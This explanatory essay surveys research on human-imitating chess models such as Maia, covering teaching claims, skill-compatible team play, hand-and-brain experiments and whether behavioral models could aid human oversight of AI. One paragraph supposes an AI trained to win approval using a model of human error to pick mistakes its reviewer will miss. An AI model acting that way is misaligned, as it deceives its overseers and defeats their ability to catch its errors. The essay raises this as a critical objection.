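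### Whether students benefit

In BBC Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, raised the most basic objection to the teaching claim. He said many AI researchers get distracted by measures such as prediction accuracy and "do not properly assess the benefits (if any) to the student". He also doubted that an AI could match a human teacher's ability to judge a pupil's mood and inspire a love of learning.

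Bentley's first point applies to Maia. None of the papers cited here reports a controlled study of whether people who train with Maia improve more than people who don't. The Maia-2 paper includes a randomized experiment with human players, but it measured how often they asked for a rematch, which was 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% against the original. Tang and colleagues leave developing teaching tools to later work and say that Maia-2 cannot currently replace skilled coaches. *Mimetic Models* calls it an open question whether practicing against a model of an opponent is better than traditional preparation.

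A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign players to study either their largest errors, as ranked by an engine, or the errors that Maia predicts are common at their level and rarer above it. Both groups would study for the same amount of time and get the same kind of explanation. Researchers would then compare how often each group blundered in new positions and how their ratings had changed months later. Studying the engine's list might work just as well, since a player's largest errors may already include most of those worth studying.

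## Working with people, oversight and uses beyond chess

Anderson's group has also studied games in which a weak player and a strong program play on the same side, so each has to continue from the other's moves. The strongest program can be a poor partner, because its best move may depend on a follow-up that the weaker player won't find.

Suppose you and an engine play as a team, and a coin flip decides which of you makes each move. The engine can launch an attack that gives your team a 90% chance of winning if the engine moves next and 30% if you do. Or it can make a quieter move that gives your team a 75% chance if the engine moves next and 65% if you do. An engine playing alone should attack, but on your team it should make the quieter move, which gives an average chance of 70%, compared with 60% for the attack.

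In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) set out to build strong chess programs that are skill-compatible, meaning that they choose actions a weaker partner can follow up successfully. Karim Hamade, a master's student whom Anderson advised, explained the motivation in the University of Toronto's *MSc grad Karim Hamade explores human-AI compatibility through chess*, saying that collaboration with AI in complex settings is held back because "we often can't follow up on the machines' decisions".

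### Two team games

In both of the paper's games, two pairs compete, each with a strong and a weak player. In "stochastic tag team", a coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may hand control to its driver at any moment.

The other game, hand and brain, is already popular with human players. The strong partner, or brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner, or hand, chooses a move with it. This resembles software that narrows a list of stocks before a person makes the final pick. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker partner, he often picks inferior moves that suit the partner better.

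The weak player on both sides was Maia 1100, which imitates people at about the 20th percentile of Lichess players. One team's strong player was a version of Leela rated around 3050. The other team replaced Leela with one of three new programs:

- **Tree** adds search to Maia. It looks ahead through the moves Maia considers likely and scores the results with Maia's own evaluations, so it never consults a superhuman engine.
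- **Expector** does the calculation in the example above. In tag team, it considers every combination of strong and weak players who might make the next two moves, predicts what each would do, and picks the move with the best average result. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
- **Attuned** is Leela with extra training on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. It learns from experience what tends to happen when a weak partner takes over.

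The table gives each program's score, counting a draw as half a win. The last column shows how the tag-team versions did against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three new programs were better partners than Leela but lost to it badly on their own. By Elo's formula, Expector on its own played about 315 points worse than Leela, but its tag team played about 120 points better than Leela's. Being weak isn't enough to make a program a good partner, since a team with Maia in both roles lost heavily.

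### Helping a partner or tricking an opponent

In tag team, Expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21. The improvement in the weak partner's moves was about four times as large as the strong player's sacrifice.

Not all of that difference came from helping, because Expector could also set traps for the weak player on the opposing team. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one version that tried only to trick the opponents and another that tried only to help its partner. The tricking version scored 62.5% against Leela's team, and the helping version scored 57.0%. The second figure is probably the better guide to the value of compatibility in work that doesn't involve beating a weaker opponent.

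The hand-and-brain results should be read with the same caution. Tree was the best brain, but its choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse. It seems to have won partly by leaving opponents in positions where they made bigger mistakes.

A compatible program also needs a fairly accurate estimate of its partner's skill. Programs built for Maia 1900 still beat Leela when paired with Maia 1100, scoring between 51% and 57%. Programs built for Maia 1100 often failed when paired with Maia 1900, and Attuned fell to 37.5% in hand and brain. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the programs built for weak players took risks to set traps that stronger players avoided. If so, a designer who is unsure how good the partner will be should assume a stronger one.

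The researchers also paired Expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players while it used only the generic Maia nearest in rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela's team by a statistically significant margin in 18 of the 23. But knowing a partner's strength doesn't help much if the partner makes different kinds of mistakes than expected. Expector and Attuned both scored 44% when the weak player was a version of Stockfish limited to about Maia 1100's strength.

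Hamade and colleagues tested only programs as partners, so their results will carry over to people only if people play enough like Maia. They leave experiments with human players to future work. The Maia Chess website says the paper explains how to build training bots "that play at your level", a possible use that the experiments did not test.

### Hand and brain with human players

Other researchers have paired people with Maia. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club played hand and brain with a Maia model set to a rating of 1500. The players, rated from 400 to 2200, could choose either role before each move. They knew their teammate was an AI but not how strong it was.

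The teams won 13 games, lost 4 and drew 4 against a computer opponent set near each player's own rating. This is weak evidence of compatibility, because a 1500-rated teammate greatly helps a 400-rated player. The players' average ratings of the partnership were at or below the midpoint on scales from 0 to 6: 3.0 for trust, 2.7 for satisfaction and 2.4 for how well the two worked as a team. One player said the AI's moves were "either reasonable or really, really stupid", and another suspected it of playing badly on purpose.

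Kevin Yang, a chess master and one of the researchers, had described an earlier, eight-player stage of the work on the blog of Chessable, a chess-training company. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Yang blamed the poor teamwork on clashing intentions, a lack of feedback from the AI and the effort of choosing a role every turn, which the experiment's rules required. Yang also reported that players switched roles more often in complex positions, but Nargund and colleagues, who studied 21 players, found no significant difference in how critical the position was before a switch.

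This study tested something different from Hamade's, because the human players' partner was an ordinary Maia, which isn't designed to account for its teammate. Nobody played with Stockfish or a skill-compatible program instead, so the low ratings don't show whether Maia was a better or worse partner than those would have been. But they suggest that people may not find an AI easy to work with even if it makes human-like moves.

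Another cooperative game provides better evidence that adapting to people helps. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, a 2026 paper, describes a program that adjusts its behavior to its partner's. With human partners, the program earned joint rewards 22% to 47% higher than a rival method did. A similar chess experiment would pair people with Leela and with Expector, then compare their results.

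### When one partner is much stronger

If a program is good enough, a human partner may have little to add. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) examined this with a simulated team of Maia 1900 and a Leela network of similar strength. When the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them.

Against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40.0% and Leela 35.2%. When a much stronger Stockfish managed the two as a team, they scored at most 50.1%, although that Stockfish would have scored 94.2% playing alone. With a manager that had learned only from the team's results and didn't see the proposed moves, they scored 54.4%. Stockfish judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, whereas the learned manager had been trained on what happened when Maia and Leela played on. This supports Anderson's view that a model of the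 people involved can help more than extra skill at the task.

The benefit shrank as Leela got stronger. Once the gap between Leela and Maia was large enough, neither manager made the team better than Leela alone. An "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue still found moments where Maia's move was better, but these were rare and hard to recognize.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments covering many kinds of tasks. On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the combination did not beat whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI is superhuman, adding a person may well make the results worse, so the reason for keeping one involved has to be something other than better results, such as enjoyment or oversight.

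### The missing argument about oversight

Oversight is the least developed part of the case. In 2020, McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson cited rules requiring human oversight as one reason people would stay involved in important decisions. They also wrote that a program which understood when people go wrong "would clearly be a valuable guide to human partners". But they did not test whether a behavioral model helps anyone supervise an AI.

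The argument they would need can be reconstructed from the 2020 and 2024 papers, though neither states it in full:

1. In some fields, people will have to oversee decisions that AI makes better than they do.
2. They can catch the AI's mistakes only when they can judge its choices, and they will find this harder in some cases than in others.
3. A model of people at their level of skill can predict which cases those are.
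4. So the model could improve oversight, either by warning people about those cases or by steering the AI toward choices they can check.

The third step is the weakest because Maia learns from people choosing their own moves, which is a different task from reviewing someone else's. You might never find a queen sacrifice in your own game but see at once why it works when someone shows you. You might also approve a bad move you would never have thought of playing.

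Skill-compatibility doesn't fill this gap. Hamade and colleagues call an AI's action interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. That definition is useful for a partner who has to take over, but an overseer also has to know when to reject an action, and neither of the team games lets anyone reject a move. Some human players in Nargund's study gave their teammate the benefit of the doubt. One wondered whether a puzzling choice had "some deeper reasoning I didn't think about", although the choice came from a model of 1500-rated players.

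Researchers could test the argument by asking players to review an engine's recommendations after secretly replacing some of them with mistakes. Half the players would get warnings from a model of human error. To support the argument, the warnings would have to help those players catch more of the mistakes without making them reject many more good moves.

### Three objections to using human models for oversight

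Imitating people does not give an AI good values. If loan officers treat some applicants unfairly, an accurate model of their decisions will be unfair in the same way. This is a serious problem if the model makes the decisions. It is less serious if the model only predicts what a human reviewer will overlook, because people can use a prediction of bias to correct it. In the 2020 paper, Anderson and his co-authors aim only to align behavior and make no claim about goals.

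A model of human error also helps anyone who wants to exploit those errors. Expector's results are direct evidence, because it gained more from tricking a weak opponent than from helping a weak partner. An AI trained to win approval could undermine oversight by using such a model to find the mistakes its reviewer is least likely to notice. The group says it aims to teach people rather than exploit them, but that aim does not prevent this use, and neither the 2020 nor the 2024 paper proposes a safeguard against it.

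The hardest objection to answer is that once AI outperforms people at a task, there may be no human decisions left to learn from. People kept playing chess after computers overtook them, but in other fields they could stop making decisions themselves and still have to approve the AI's. A model of those reviewers would need records of what they saw, what they approved and which mistakes they missed. Companies could collect these records, but it would often take them a long time to learn which approvals were mistakes.

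Even in chess, data on the strongest players is scarce. *Matilda* found that bots and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up at least three-quarters of its raw data from players rated above 3000. After removing them, the test at that level covered only 105 people. The model's accuracy on their blitz games rose from 60.1% to 66.1% when it was given Stockfish's evaluations of the moves Maia-3 rated as likely. The gain was largest where Maia-3's top predicted move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. An engine can therefore make up for some missing data by showing what very strong players are likely to calculate correctly, but oversight depends more on predicting what people will get wrong.

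### How the idea has spread

The original group has helped spread these ideas. MIT's *The crucial human component in computing and AI* describes Kleinberg's keynote at an MIT symposium on April 30. He warned that when a person takes over from a chess engine, "the algorithm knows what it wants to do next, but the human doesn't". He compared this to *The Fellowship of the Ring*, in which the wizard Gandalf leads a group on a dangerous quest and then disappears, leaving them to continue alone. He, Hamade and Anderson had studied the same problem in tag-team chess.

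Researchers outside the group have mostly adopted the models and tests. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) cites Maia and lets users describe the player they want in ordinary language, including the player's strength and opening. Siu and Istead keep a Leela network fixed and train an added network to adjust its choices toward human ones, so the original engine network is still available without the adjustments. This comes closer than Maia-3 to combining strong and human-like play in one system, but its purpose is to control the style of play, not to teach or supervise anyone.

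*Amadeus* uses the Maia-3 design to simulate matches between models of real players. It compared games between models of eight elite players with 1,609 real games. One method reproduced the players' choice of openings well, and of the 40,320 ways to match the models to the players, the correct one gave the closest fit. That method barely improved predictions of who won, while another helped more with results than with openings. The paper suggests that similar simulations could eventually cover teams and larger social systems, but it tests only chess.

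*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) tests language models working with chess engines, and gives Maia as an example of only one of four kinds of collaboration. The others are judging features of a position, such as its difficulty, explaining which side is better, and explaining why someone made a move. The paper treats predicting people as a much smaller part of the problem than Anderson does.

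Work on chess concepts gives some independent support for Anderson's starting point. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied the layers of a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper ones. This suggests that a strong engine may evaluate positions differently from a person even when it starts from familiar features, but it doesn't show that a model of human moves is the best way to bridge the difference.

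### Predicting people outside games

The 2020 paper left high-stakes decisions, online settings and the physical world to future work. Hamade and colleagues wrote that their paper "does not speak directly" to other fields, though they think Expector's short-range predictions and Attuned's training with a weak partner could work elsewhere. Tree is very specific to chess, and Expector would be hard to run in tasks like driving, where actions vary continuously.

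The broadest comparison is Centaur, a model of people's choices in psychology experiments, unrelated to the human-computer chess teams of the same name. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wanted to move toward a single theory of human cognition, a long-standing goal in psychology.

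Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialized models and 56% for Llama before the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the paper's results.) It also predicted choices well in some unfamiliar experiments, such as a task about magic carpets when the version in its training data was about spaceships looking for treasure.

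So individual human decisions can be predicted well beyond board games. But Centaur is not a test of the rest of Anderson's case. Its data contains little about how participants differ, so the model has no equivalent of Maia's rating setting. Most of the experiments are about how people learn and choose, and Binz and colleagues did not use the predictions to help anyone do a task better or to supervise an AI.

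Binz and colleagues also make a stronger claim about the mind than Anderson needs. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they hold that reproducing people's behavior indicates some underlying alignment with how people think. As evidence, they report that training on human choices made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans, though the improvement was very small for people reading sentences. A tutor or teammate could use accurate predictions even if the model reached them in a completely different way from people.

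*Amadeus* also cites an example from outside games, in which Park and colleagues built language-model agents of 1,052 real people from interviews and surveys. On new survey questions, the agents matched people's answers 86% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But a survey has no equivalent of a chess blunder, so it can't show whether a model would help someone make better decisions.

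In medicine, law, hiring and lending, the fields the 2020 paper names, it is often hard to tell better decisions from worse ones. Stockfish can evaluate every possible move in a chess game, including those nobody played, but a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. The bank could train a model on its records to predict its loan officers' decisions, but those records would not show which rejections were mistakes.
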